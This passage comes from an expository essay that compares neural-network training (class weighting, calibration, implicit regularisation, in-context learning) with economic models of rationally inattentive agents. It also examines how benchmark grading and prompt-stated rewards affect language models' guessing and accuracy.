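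That bunching can destroy information a user needs. Suppose equal-weight training sorts patients into two equal groups with risks of 0.2% and 1.4%. A hospital with a 1% treatment threshold would treat the second group. If weighted training instead produced groups with risks of 0.7% and 0.9%, the hospital would treat nobody, and changing the threshold afterwards would not recover the original groups. Because users can ignore distinctions they don't need, the more spread-out posteriors are at least as good for anyone who uses them optimally.

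Gans presents the theorem as a rationale for the findings of Autor and colleagues, but their weights do not meet its condition because the heavy weight exceeded 1 in both applications. He warns that the condition "must be checked rather than taken for granted". With weights of 99 and 1, the same reasoning implies that weighted training should instead produce the more informative posteriors.

### Noisy gradients and fading weights

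Machine learning has its own explanations, which don't treat the network as an agent. Networks train on small batches of images and adjust their parameters after each batch. The X-ray batches contained 16 images, so only about one batch in 21 included a pneumonia case. When a batch did include one, that image carried about 87% of the batch's total weight. Most adjustments therefore used no pneumonia images, and a few depended almost entirely on one patient.

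*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) analyses this problem by comparing two ways to emphasise a group. Reweighting multiplies the group's loss, while resampling draws its examples more often. Both give the same average gradient, but reweighting can make the gradient much noisier. In one simple example, a group made up 10% of the sample but should have counted for 60%. Training started near the better of two solutions. At the learning rate used, each step multiplied the expected squared distance from that solution by 1.30 under reweighting and by 0.55 under resampling. The reweighted run soon ended up at the worse solution.

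Their formulas imply that reweighting multiplies the chosen group's contribution to the noise by the ratio of its weight to the average weight. This ratio is about 77 for pneumonia, 45 for cardiomegaly, 30 for pneumothorax and 9 for infiltration. The corresponding losses from weighted training were 7.0%, 4.5%, 6.2% and 1.4%. The loss was largest for the disease with the highest ratio and smallest for the one with the lowest, but four diseases are too few to establish a pattern. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the 27% gap for cats, because their ratio is also only about 9 and a batch of 512 photographs contains around 50 cats.

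Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that equal-weight training gives more precise estimates. They object that it should then outperform weighted training even without conversion, whereas its raw scores did much worse on the weighted loss. This objection is weak because raw scores estimate the risk itself, while the weighted loss is minimised by an inflated version of it, so the raw scores would do badly however precise they were. Equal-weight training did do better after conversion, as the statistical explanation predicts.

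The effect of weights can also fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to separate cats from dogs with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after 1,000 epochs the share of images classified as dogs was similar at most weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on an image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Once a network fits every training image, it has no training errors left to trade off, so the weights have little effect.

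Later work supports and qualifies this finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, offered a theoretical explanation based on the solutions that gradient descent tends to favour. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the fading on CIFAR-10, but found clear effects of weighting under L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that how far measures like this restore the effect depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights. An engineer who sets weights of 99 to 1 may therefore get a classifier that reflects a different ratio.

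Fading cannot explain the pneumonia result, because scores from weighted training did far better on the weighted loss than raw scores from equal-weight training, so the weights still had an effect. Fading could explain the results for photographs, where Autor and colleagues do not report the raw scores. If the weights had faded, the weighted transformers' scores would be close to ordinary probabilities. Converting only the other networks' scores would then produce a gap even if both sets of networks had learned equally well.

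### Telling the explanations apart

The cleanest test would replace reweighting with resampling, drawing pneumonia images 99 times as often and giving every image the same penalty. The modelled agent would face the same expected loss, so the economic explanation predicts the same poor signal. The noise explanation predicts that much of the gap would disappear. Larger batches would provide a similar test without changing the loss. Even if the gap remained in both tests, that would not prove the economic explanation, because the training set contains only about 190 pneumonia images and a network could memorise them under either method.

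Any such test should first recalibrate the weighted networks' scores to match observed frequencies on separate images, so that it compares only the networks' signals.

Gans proposes another test, which averages the amount by which the recalibrated risks exceed each cutoff *k*, counting risks below *k* as zero. If weighting bunches the posteriors together, the weighted network should have a lower average than the unweighted one at every cutoff where the two differ. Gans treats systematic crossings, where the weighted network's average is lower at some cutoffs and higher at others, as evidence against his mechanism. But the curvature table suggests that a crossing could support a different economic explanation, in which the weighted network learns more about very low risks and less about high ones. Noise would more likely make the network worse at all risk levels.

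In the earlier X-ray experiment, which averaged scores across networks, the signal from training at 0.99 was only about 0.4% worse than the best one by its own loss. Autor and colleagues attribute the 7% gap in the multi-class experiment to the greater number of classes. But averaging would also have removed much of the noise from individual training runs, so we would expect the X-ray gap to be smaller if noise were the cause too. Training the multi-class network many times and averaging its scores would show how much of the 7% remains.

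### When to keep the costs in training

The advice to train with equal weights doesn't depend on which explanation is right. A hospital can train one network and adjust the threshold when its priorities change, without retraining. Autor and colleagues generalise the conversion to cases where some wrong diagnoses are worse than others. In those cases, the optimal score for each label is its expected utility divided by the sum of all the labels' expected utilities.

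Engineers already used such corrections. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) describes earlier work by Menon and colleagues that adjusts a trained network's outputs for a change in how common each class is. With two classes, this amounts to moving the threshold. Autor and colleagues add the claim that putting the costs into the training loss can be counterproductive even when the results are measured by that loss.

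The advice has exceptions. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) compares two ways of meeting a capacity constraint, which here is a requirement on the classifier's output and is unrelated to capacity-constrained learning. Its classifier labels each case based on similar past cases. Taking the constraint into account when tuning the scores worked better than moving the threshold afterwards, especially when the classes were most unequal. This shows that a user's objective can help in choosing a classifier's settings, but it does not contradict Autor and colleagues, because the method involves no gradients. An engineer could use the weighted loss to choose settings while still training with equal weights.

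Gans allows an exception when interpreting detailed probabilities takes effort, because a cruder prediction may then serve a doctor better. He cites a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. In his model, someone who would use a classifier trained either way is better off with weighted training if the effort it saves is worth more than the information it loses. This holds only if the doctor has no effortless way to simplify the prediction. If the software can turn each probability into a recommendation by applying the hospital's threshold, the doctor avoids the effort and the network can still train with equal weights.

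## Does anything in training correspond to the cost?

The modelled agent picks a signal and makes the best use of it. An as-if model does not need these steps to have counterparts in training. But if part of the training procedure carried out either step, analysts could predict when the as-if model will hold and when it will fail. Training contains a good candidate for the optimal use of signals, but the candidates for the information cost fit less well.

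### Easy gains

A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty, as it does for squared loss and unweighted log loss. A network that output the true probability for every image would minimise a proper loss and be calibrated. Real networks are far less accurate than that, yet many are still calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a much weaker condition, which is that the loss would not fall if someone altered the finished scores by a fixed rule, such as turning every 0.9 into 0.7.

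They prove that scores are perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule lowers the expected loss. Correcting overconfident scores lowers the loss, but if every score matches the observed frequency, any change can only raise it. For proper losses, this condition is the same as NIAS, because each rule works by replacing every occurrence of one score with another. Caplin and colleagues knew of no condition like NIAS in machine learning.

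Real networks are only roughly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version for squared loss. It allows only gentle rules, in which the correction changes no faster than the score does. Let the gap be the largest reduction in loss that a gentle rule can achieve. Let the calibration error be the highest average value of (*Y* − *s*) × *w*(*s*), where *Y* is 1 or 0, *s* is the score, and *w* is any equally gentle function with values between −1 and 1. Then

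error² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × error.

Suppose a network gives every image a score of 0.9 and is right about 70% of them, so its calibration error is 0.2. Lowering the scores to 0.7 reduces the squared loss from 0.25 to 0.21, a drop of 0.04, which is the square of the calibration error. If no gentle rule for adjusting the scores can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

Whether a network is calibrated therefore depends on whether training leaves such gains unachieved. A deep network can represent a gentle correction with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained network to include it already. They call this step "informal and speculative" for gradient descent.

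A bound on calibration error has been proved for an idealised learner that minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity. If a gentle correction adds at most one unit of complexity, it cannot lower the loss by more than λ, since otherwise the learner would have included it. The calibration error is therefore at most the square root of λ. This learner resembles the agent in costly learning, except that the agent can change its response to a signal without penalty. For the learner, the change can carry a penalty of up to λ, so it uses its signal only approximately optimally.

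### Where the gains go unclaimed

Some models cannot represent the correction. A standard example is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Błasiok and colleagues consider a single input *x* that is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of each class is 50%, but the fitted curve rises steadily. Flattening the curve there would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot do this.

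Other networks can represent the correction, but learning it would not lower their training loss. A large network can fit every image in a small training set almost perfectly. Its scores of 0.99 are then right on the training images, even if the same scores are right only 80% of the time on new images. A network is calibrated on new images only if no easy change would lower its test loss. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was overconfident, and why models trained on enormous datasets, where training loss and test loss are nearly equal, tend not to be. For the X-ray networks, averaging probably provided some of the benefit of more data.

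Language models are a harder test of the account because they produce text rather than a score. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the most common answer's share of the 50 as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, that answer should be right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

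Their argument has three steps, and they prove only the first in full:

1. A model is calibrated in this sense if and only if its loss would not fall under any rule such as "when the top answer has a 70% share, make every wording of it less likely".
2. Training on log loss finds any rule of this kind that is easy to learn. This is an assumption, with proofs of weaker versions.
3. The rule is easy to learn if the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, because it has to start adjusting its probabilities at the first word. The proof shows that such a model needs only a small addition to carry out the rule, not that training will produce that addition.

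The account predicts that base models, which have only learned to predict the next word or piece of a word, will be calibrated when they answer directly. In more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models answering directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases, even the smallest models. Further training that rewards preferred answers doesn't use log loss, so the account doesn't predict calibration afterwards. In one family of models, the base model and a version trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on preferences between answers was not.

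Reasoning step by step also broke calibration on mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right but often made up a much smaller share of their answers than its accuracy warranted. A model that has to work out an answer cannot predict beforehand what it will be, so it cannot easily make the adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was usually better calibrated.

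The economic model assumes optimal use of a signal. The training account explains when to expect it, and correctly predicts that the same base model will pass when it answers immediately and fail when it reasons first. But it doesn't explain how much a network learns. A classifier that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between patients, so a counterpart to the information cost has to come from outside this account.

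### A penalty in the step size

Caplin and colleagues suggest looking at implicit regularisation, the idea that training favours some solutions as if the loss contained an extra penalty. They call such a penalty analogous to their information cost. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) derives one from the size of the steps in gradient descent.

Gradient descent replaces the parameters θ with θ − *h*∇E(θ), where E is the loss, ∇E is its gradient and *h* is the learning rate. If the parameters instead slid continuously downhill for a time *h*, the slope would change along the way, and they would arrive at approximately

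θ − *h*∇E + (*h*²/2) H∇E,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of E. The actual step lacks the last term. A continuous path can match the step only if the loss includes something that cancels this term, and the gradient of (*h*/4)‖∇E‖² is exactly (*h*/2) H∇E. To a close approximation, gradient descent therefore follows the smooth downhill path of

E + (*h*/4)‖∇E‖².

For example, if E is θ²/2, θ starts at 1 and *h* is 0.2, one step of gradient descent takes θ to 0.8. The smooth path on the original loss leads to 0.819, and the smooth path on the modified loss leads to 0.803.

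The penalty steers training away from steep regions. Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates led to flatter solutions with higher test accuracy, unless the rates were so large that training became unstable. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly also raised test accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was responsible for the gains from larger learning rates.

Their derivation covers training on all the data at once. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) applies the same method to training on small batches. The method assumes a very smooth loss. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), each small-batch step follows the batch's own loss plus *h*/4 times the squared norm of that loss's gradient.

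### Why this is not an information cost

In the costly-learning model, two networks with the same signal must have the same information cost. The gradient penalty doesn't meet this requirement, because it depends on how the parameters produce a prediction as well as on the prediction itself. Barrett and Dherin study a small model that predicts *abx* from an input *x*, with parameters *a* and *b* and a loss of half the squared error. Suppose *x* is 1 and the correct answer is 2. With *a* = *b* = 1, the prediction is 1 and the squared gradient norm is 2. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1/4, the prediction and the loss are the same, but the squared gradient norm is about 16.

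The gradient penalty also disappears when training reaches a minimum, because the gradient there is zero. It changes the path that training takes, and so affects which minimum training reaches. An information cost, by contrast, applies to the signal the agent ends up with.

A higher information cost and a larger gradient penalty also affect test performance differently. If the cost rose, the modelled agent would never choose a signal that was more valuable for its decision, and would often choose a less valuable one. But in Barrett and Dherin's experiments, a larger gradient penalty improved accuracy on new images. The penalty seems to reduce how much networks fit chance patterns in the training set, which makes their signals on new images more informative.

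The most serious mismatch for the X-ray experiment is that the penalty depends on the loss, whereas Caplin and colleagues require an information cost that is "not specific to the loss function provided". Raising the weight on one image from 1 to 99 multiplies that image's gradient by 99 and the square of the gradient by 9,801, so changing the class weights changes the penalty as well as the stakes.

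### Ten times the stakes

Multiplying the whole loss by a constant *c* isolates this problem, because it raises the stakes without changing which scores are optimal. Suppose an agent chooses signal 1 when the multiplier is *c*₁ and signal 2 when the multiplier is a larger number, *c*₂. Let L₁ and L₂ be the expected losses with those signals at the original scale. NIAC then requires

*c*₁L₁ + *c*₂L₂ ≤ *c*₁L₂ + *c*₂L₁.

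This means that (*c*₂ − *c*₁)(L₁ − L₂) ≥ 0, so L₂ cannot be larger than L₁. Higher stakes never raise the signal's expected loss, and they often lower it. With a Shannon cost, two equally common classes and a fixed reward for each correct label, an agent that is 70% accurate would become 99.98% accurate if the stakes were multiplied by ten.

Training methods respond quite differently.

| | Effect of multiplying the loss by ten |
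|---|---|
| Costly learning | The information cost matters a tenth as much relative to the loss |
| Gradient descent | Steps are ten times as long, and the gradient penalty matters ten times as much relative to the loss |
| Gradient descent with a tenth of the learning rate | None |
| Adam and RMSprop | Almost none |
| Training with a fixed penalty on large parameters | The penalty matters a tenth as much relative to the loss |

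If the loss E is multiplied by a factor *c* to represent the stakes, the modified loss for gradient descent with step size *h* becomes *c*E + (*h*/4)*c*²‖∇E‖², or *c* times [E + (*ch*/4)‖∇E‖²]. Raising the stakes therefore increases the weight of the gradient penalty relative to E, whereas it reduces the relative weight of an information cost.

Longer steps can still look like a response to incentives. Take the loss θ²/2 again, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a limit of ten steps. At the original scale, training covers about 65% of the distance to the minimum. At ten times that scale, it reaches the minimum in one step. But at 30 times the original scale, the higher stakes make the result worse, because each step overshoots the minimum and doubles the distance to it. After ten steps, that distance is 1,024 times what it was at the start. If the same thing happened to the loss on test images,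 the networks trained at the original scale and at 30 times that scale would fail NIAC, since swapping their signals would lower their combined loss. An engineer would fix this by reducing the learning rate, which undoes the rescaling.

Adam, the method behind the X-ray networks, makes that adjustment automatically, and so does the similar RMSprop. For each parameter, Adam takes a step of roughly

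*h* × *m* / (√*v* + ε),

where *m* is the average gradient, *v* is the average squared gradient and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSprop uses the latest gradient in place of *m*. Multiplying the loss by *c* multiplies both *m* and √*v* by *c*, which cancels except for ε. If a parameter's gradient is steadily 0.001 and ε is 0.00000001, even a hundredfold increase in the loss lengthens the step by only about one part in 100,000. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the analysis of hidden penalties to both methods. Whatever penalty describes their paths must also be almost unaffected by the scale of the loss, because the steps are.

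Suppose training produces exactly the same network at every scale. This doesn't violate NIAC, because all the signals are identical, so moving them around a cycle changes nothing and the two sides of the inequality are equal. But the information cost then no longer describes a trade-off. If some other signal would lower the original loss by 0.01, its extra cost must be at least 0.01 to explain why training did not produce it. At 1,000 times the scale, the extra cost must be at least 10, and this minimum grows without limit as the scale increases. At very small scales, the network's own signal can't cost noticeably more than any worse signal, or the agent would have switched to the cheaper one. The cost is therefore zero for the observed signal and infinite for anything better, which is equivalent to capacity-constrained learning.

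### Penalties that do act like costs

A penalty that engineers add to the loss is a better match for the cost. Classic weight decay, for example, adds λ‖θ‖², which discourages large parameters. Gans points out that such terms do not scale with the class weights, and he includes them, along with limited data and early stopping, among the frictions that his cost function represents.

We can construct the cost by letting K be, for each signal, the smallest value of λ‖θ‖² among all parameter settings that produce it. K depends on the signal and not on the loss. The same construction fails for the gradient penalty, which changes with the loss. If training finds the true minimum, and the network can turn any signal into optimal scores without increasing the penalty, the network behaves exactly like the agent in costly learning. Real training does not guarantee either condition. Some versions of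 Adam also apply weight decay separately from the gradient, so the scale of the loss again makes almost no difference.

Another possible counterpart to the cost is the computing used in training, which depends on the stopping rule. Caplin and colleagues suggest that a network might train for more epochs under some losses because its loss has not yet settled. Suppose a program stops when an epoch improves the loss by less than 0.0001. If the loss is multiplied by ten, the program continues until the improvement on the original scale is below 0.00001. The higher stakes therefore lead to more training, which may produce a better signal if the network doesn't start to overfit. A rule based on the percentage improvement would remove the effect.

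### A cost measured in advance

The best-developed parallel comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences generated from a fixed number of tasks, D. They used three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, predicting the output of a noisy linear formula, and labelling items by comparing them with labelled examples.

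In each case a network can predict the next item in two ways. A memorising predictor treats the sequence as coming from one of the D training tasks and infers which one. A generalising predictor allows for every task that could have been drawn. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and the network is given a sequence of three red balls and one blue. The memorising predictor gives an 84% chance that the next ball is red, because the draws probably came from the first urn. The generalising predictor gives 67% if every mix of the two colours was equally likely at the outset.

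Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, yet the transformers often generalised. They did so more when there were many tasks, and at intermediate numbers of tasks they generalised at first and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns by a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, in which the weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and

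η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. As N grows, the memorising predictor's lower loss eventually outweighs its extra complexity. More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex, because it has to store them all, so the switch to memorising comes later.

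The researchers fitted only three constants, α, β and γ, to the networks' outputs. The formula then predicted those outputs closely, including at combinations of N and D not used for fitting. Across 72 sets of conditions, its predictions averaged an R² of 0.97 for linear formulas, a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and an agreement of 0.92 for labelling. Some of this success comes from the two predictors themselves, since a network that clearly matches one of them is easy to predict. The trade-off matters most for the timing of the switch between them, where the predicted weights correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with a measure of which predictor the network resembled more. The formula also correctly predicted that the time until memorisation would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two observed switches departed from the predicted times.

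The model can make such predictions because its cost is measured separately from the behaviour it explains. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data with several standard programs and taking the size of the smallest file. If they had been free to choose a complexity for each number of tasks, they could have fitted every switch individually. Because they measured complexity instead, they had to fit all the switches with the same three constants. Economists who test costly learning have no such measurement, so they accept any cost that satisfies the inequalities.

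Even so, the measurement doesn't fully determine the cost, because the cost also depends on a fitted exponent, β, which sets how heavily complexity counts and was smaller for wider networks. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that compressed file size reflects how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement, and they regard this assumption as a crucial limitation. They also chose settings in which two predictors account for most of the behaviour, whereas an image classifier could learn any of countless signals.

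Their cost also measures the length of a strategy's description, not how much information a signal gives the network about the state. They varied the amount and variety of training data and the size and shape of the networks, but not the penalties for different errors. In their formula, more training acts like higher stakes because it increases the importance of the difference in loss while the complexities stay the same. Applying the method to class weights would require a measure of each signal's complexity that doesn't depend on which class weights produced the signal.

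## Do language models' errors respond to costs and benefits?

A class weight can affect an image classifier only through training, but people can set incentives for a language model in training, in grading and in the prompt. A training loss or reward changes the model's parameters. The grading rule of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, doesn't change the parameters but can influence which models developers build and release. A prompt can describe a reward or penalty, which changes only the model's input. A model might respond to an incentive in one of these places and not in another.

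### Agents whose incentives never changed

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) applied NIAS and NIAC to language models and concluded that they behave as rationally inattentive agents. In their first example, the agent assigns a comment to one of six levels of hate speech, from 0 (not hateful) to 5. This agent has two parts. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about the comment, such as whether it is dehumanising or promotes violence. A separate program then computes a posterior over the six levels and chooses the level with the lowest expected cost, using a cost function the researchers wrote.

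The agent is therefore built to use its signal optimally, so passing NIAS may show only that the second program works as intended. The data are also thin, with 200 pairs of true and chosen levels for a six-by-six table. That averages fewer than six per cell, even before the pairs are divided among the two or more decision problems that the test needs. The description of the example does not specify those problems.

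The recovered utilities were highest where the chosen level was at or near the true one, and the correct choice at level 5 had the highest utility of all. Jain and Krishnamurthy infer that the agent gives the highest utility to classifying the most toxic text. But the conditions cannot support a comparison between correct choices at different levels. Adding 10 to the utility of every choice when the true level is 5 raises the utility of a correct choice by 10, but it leaves the differences between choices unchanged and adds the same amount to both sides of every NIAC inequality. The data can therefore provide evidence about how much better a correct choice is than a wrong one at level 5, but not about the utility of the correct choice by itself.

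In another example, the language model GPT-4o-mini read Amazon reviews and answered three questions about each one, such as whether the reviewer would recommend the product. The eight possible combinations of answers were the actions. The state was whether the product was good or bad, based on its average rating, and each review star rating, from one to five, was a separate decision problem. For one-star reviews, the recovered utilities barely differed between good and bad products, and the difference grew with the review's star rating.

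One-star and five-star reviews have different text, but the model gains the same from reading either correctly. The growing contrast may therefore reflect only what reviewers write. The test also assumes the same prior in every decision problem, although one-star reviews are presumably more often about bad products. In both examples, the solver could choose separate utilities for each problem, so almost any data would pass the test, as with the image classifiers.

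### Attention and inattention

Jain and Krishnamurthy partly base their approach on the attention mechanism of transformers, which they call a special type of rational inattention. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, set out the connection mathematically. When a transformer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), it gives each earlier token a score s_i and an attention weight

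α_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ).

An agent that pays κ per unit of Shannon information chooses action *a* in state ω with probability

P(a|ω) = P(a) exp(u(a, ω)/κ) / Σ_b P(b) exp(u(b, ω)/κ),

where P(a) is how often it chooses *a* across all states. The two formulas have the same exponential form. Nguyen and Zhu show that the attention weights maximise the average score plus τ times the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread.

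The link is only formal, because any probabilities with this exponential form maximise an expression of that kind. Attention also lacks the factor P(a), which the inattentive agent adjusts to its prior and payoffs. If an inattentive agent is offered a copy of one of its options, it chooses the two copies together as often as it chose the original. In the attention formula, two tokens with equal scores get 50% each, but adding a copy of one of them raises the copies' combined share to 67%. Designers also fix τ in advance from the number of entries in the vectors that the mechanism compares, so τ doesn't measure the cost of information.

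### Errors that pretraining rewards

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give incentives a larger role, tracing models' plausible false statements to both training and grading. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Pretraining, in which a base model learns to predict a large body of text, is part of the explanation. A model that always produced "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict the text badly. When the data do not determine a person's birthday, the model minimises its log loss by spreading probability over many dates. A date drawn from those probabilities will usually be wrong.

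Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Apart from some small terms, the error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus a measure of miscalibration. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

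A model could avoid these errors by being miscalibrated, but pretraining discourages that. The miscalibration in the bound equals the slope of the loss as the probabilities of all the more likely responses are scaled by the same factor. If the slope is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. The resulting errors are therefore sensible for a model trained to minimise log loss, even though they do not serve someone who wants to know a birthday.

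### When guessing beats "I don't know"

Errors of this kind are not inevitable after pretraining, since a system could look up answers in a fixed database and produce "I don't know" when it finds none. Developers also train base models further, often partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

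Abstaining is never the best response under this right-or-wrong grading. Some answer always has a positive chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above zero, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains false claims.

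They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model should abstain.

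Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 40 of them, its best answer has a 95% chance of being right. The chance is 60% on another 30 and 20% on the remaining 30. The table gives the model's expected results.

| | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 (*t* = 50%) | Score with a penalty of 3 (*t* = 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 62 | 38 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
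| Answer the 70 likeliest | 56 | 14 | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| Answer the 40 likeliest | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

The best policy produces 38 wrong answers when they carry no penalty, 14 when the penalty is 1, and 2 when it is 3. The model has the same information in all three cases, which the economists call fixed learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore explain errors by the benefit of guessing, without any information cost.

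### From the grading rule to the model

This calculation shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not that they cause models to guess. A grading rule affects a model only if developers train for the benchmark or choose among models by their scores. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods of further training, including training on human feedback, that have reduced hallucinations even though most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so developers evidently respond to other incentives too. A more direct test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and compare how often the two versions abstain.

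To respond well to a penalty stated in the prompt, a model also needs a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability of being right to answers that are right 60% of the time. At a threshold of 75%, it would give those answers and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

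We could not tell from its errors at that threshold whether it had failed to respond to the penalty or had overestimated its chances of being right. Varying the threshold would help to distinguish these explanations. An overconfident model that responds to penalties would start to abstain on those questions once the threshold passed 90%, whereas a model that doesn't respond to them would keep answering.

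Such an experiment would also let the experimenter set and vary the utility function, which most tests of rational inattention in networks do not. NIAS would require at least a share *t* of the model's answers to be right. If the experimenter also collected a forced guess for every abstention, no more than a share *t* of those guesses should be right.

NIAC leads to a simple condition too. Let C₁ and W₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers when the penalty is λ₁, and let C₂ and W₂ be the shares at a higher penalty, λ₂. Swapping the two sets of responses must not raise the total score:

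(C₁ − λ₁W₁) + (C₂ − λ₂W₂) ≥ (C₂ − λ₁W₂) + (C₁ − λ₂W₁).

The terms for right answers cancel, which leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(W₁ − W₂) ≥ 0, where W₁ and W₂ are the shares of wrong answers under penalties λ₁ and λ₂. The share of wrong answers therefore must not rise with the penalty, whatever the information cost. A model that went from 14% wrong to 20% wrong as the penalty rose from 1 to 3 would violate this condition.

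This condition treats the stated points as the utilities. If the analyst instead multiplied each scoring rule by 1 − *t*, a right answer would earn 1 − *t* and a wrong one would lose *t*. The best response to each question would stay the same, but the same steps would require that the total number of answers, right and wrong, not rise with the threshold. The scale of the utilities therefore affects what counts as a violation, as it did with the X-ray losses.

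Someone also has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies by use. They accept arbitrary or even random thresholds as long as the prompt states them, because a single model that adjusts to the stated threshold can score best at every one. If the penalties are unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the penalty. The proposal resembles the advice to train a classifier with equal weights and move the cutoff for each hospital. Kalai and colleagues note that most earlier work left the penalties out of the instructions, except for the "risk-informing" prompts by Wu and colleagues (2025).

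### An offer of fifty cents

A prompt can also offer a reward for being right. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested such offers on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, because they wanted to know whether participants in online experiments could have a language model do the tasks for them. Each model attempted each task 20 times under every prompt.

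One prompt offered $0.50 for each correct answer, and another stated that there would be no payment. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the offer and 68.1% without it. When the prompts also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% both with and without the offer. Accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt that mentioned neither money nor human participants.

Belotti and colleagues found no statistically significant differences. Some of their printed p-values exceed 1, which is impossible, but their estimates and standard errors support the same conclusion. These figures imply that the 95% confidence interval for the first offer's effect is roughly −1 to +2 percentage points. In the ball-counting experiment, by comparison, people were 8 points more accurate at the highest reward than at the lowest.

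Most differences for a given model and task were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and they had no consistent direction. There is therefore little sign that the average was close to zero because some models improved while others got worse. Some tasks also left plenty of room for improvement. With the neutral prompt, accuracy was at least 90% on four tasks, such as adding three numbers, but 77% for reading distorted text, 37% for copying a string of symbols, 27% for counting zeros in a table and 25% for small sudoku puzzles.

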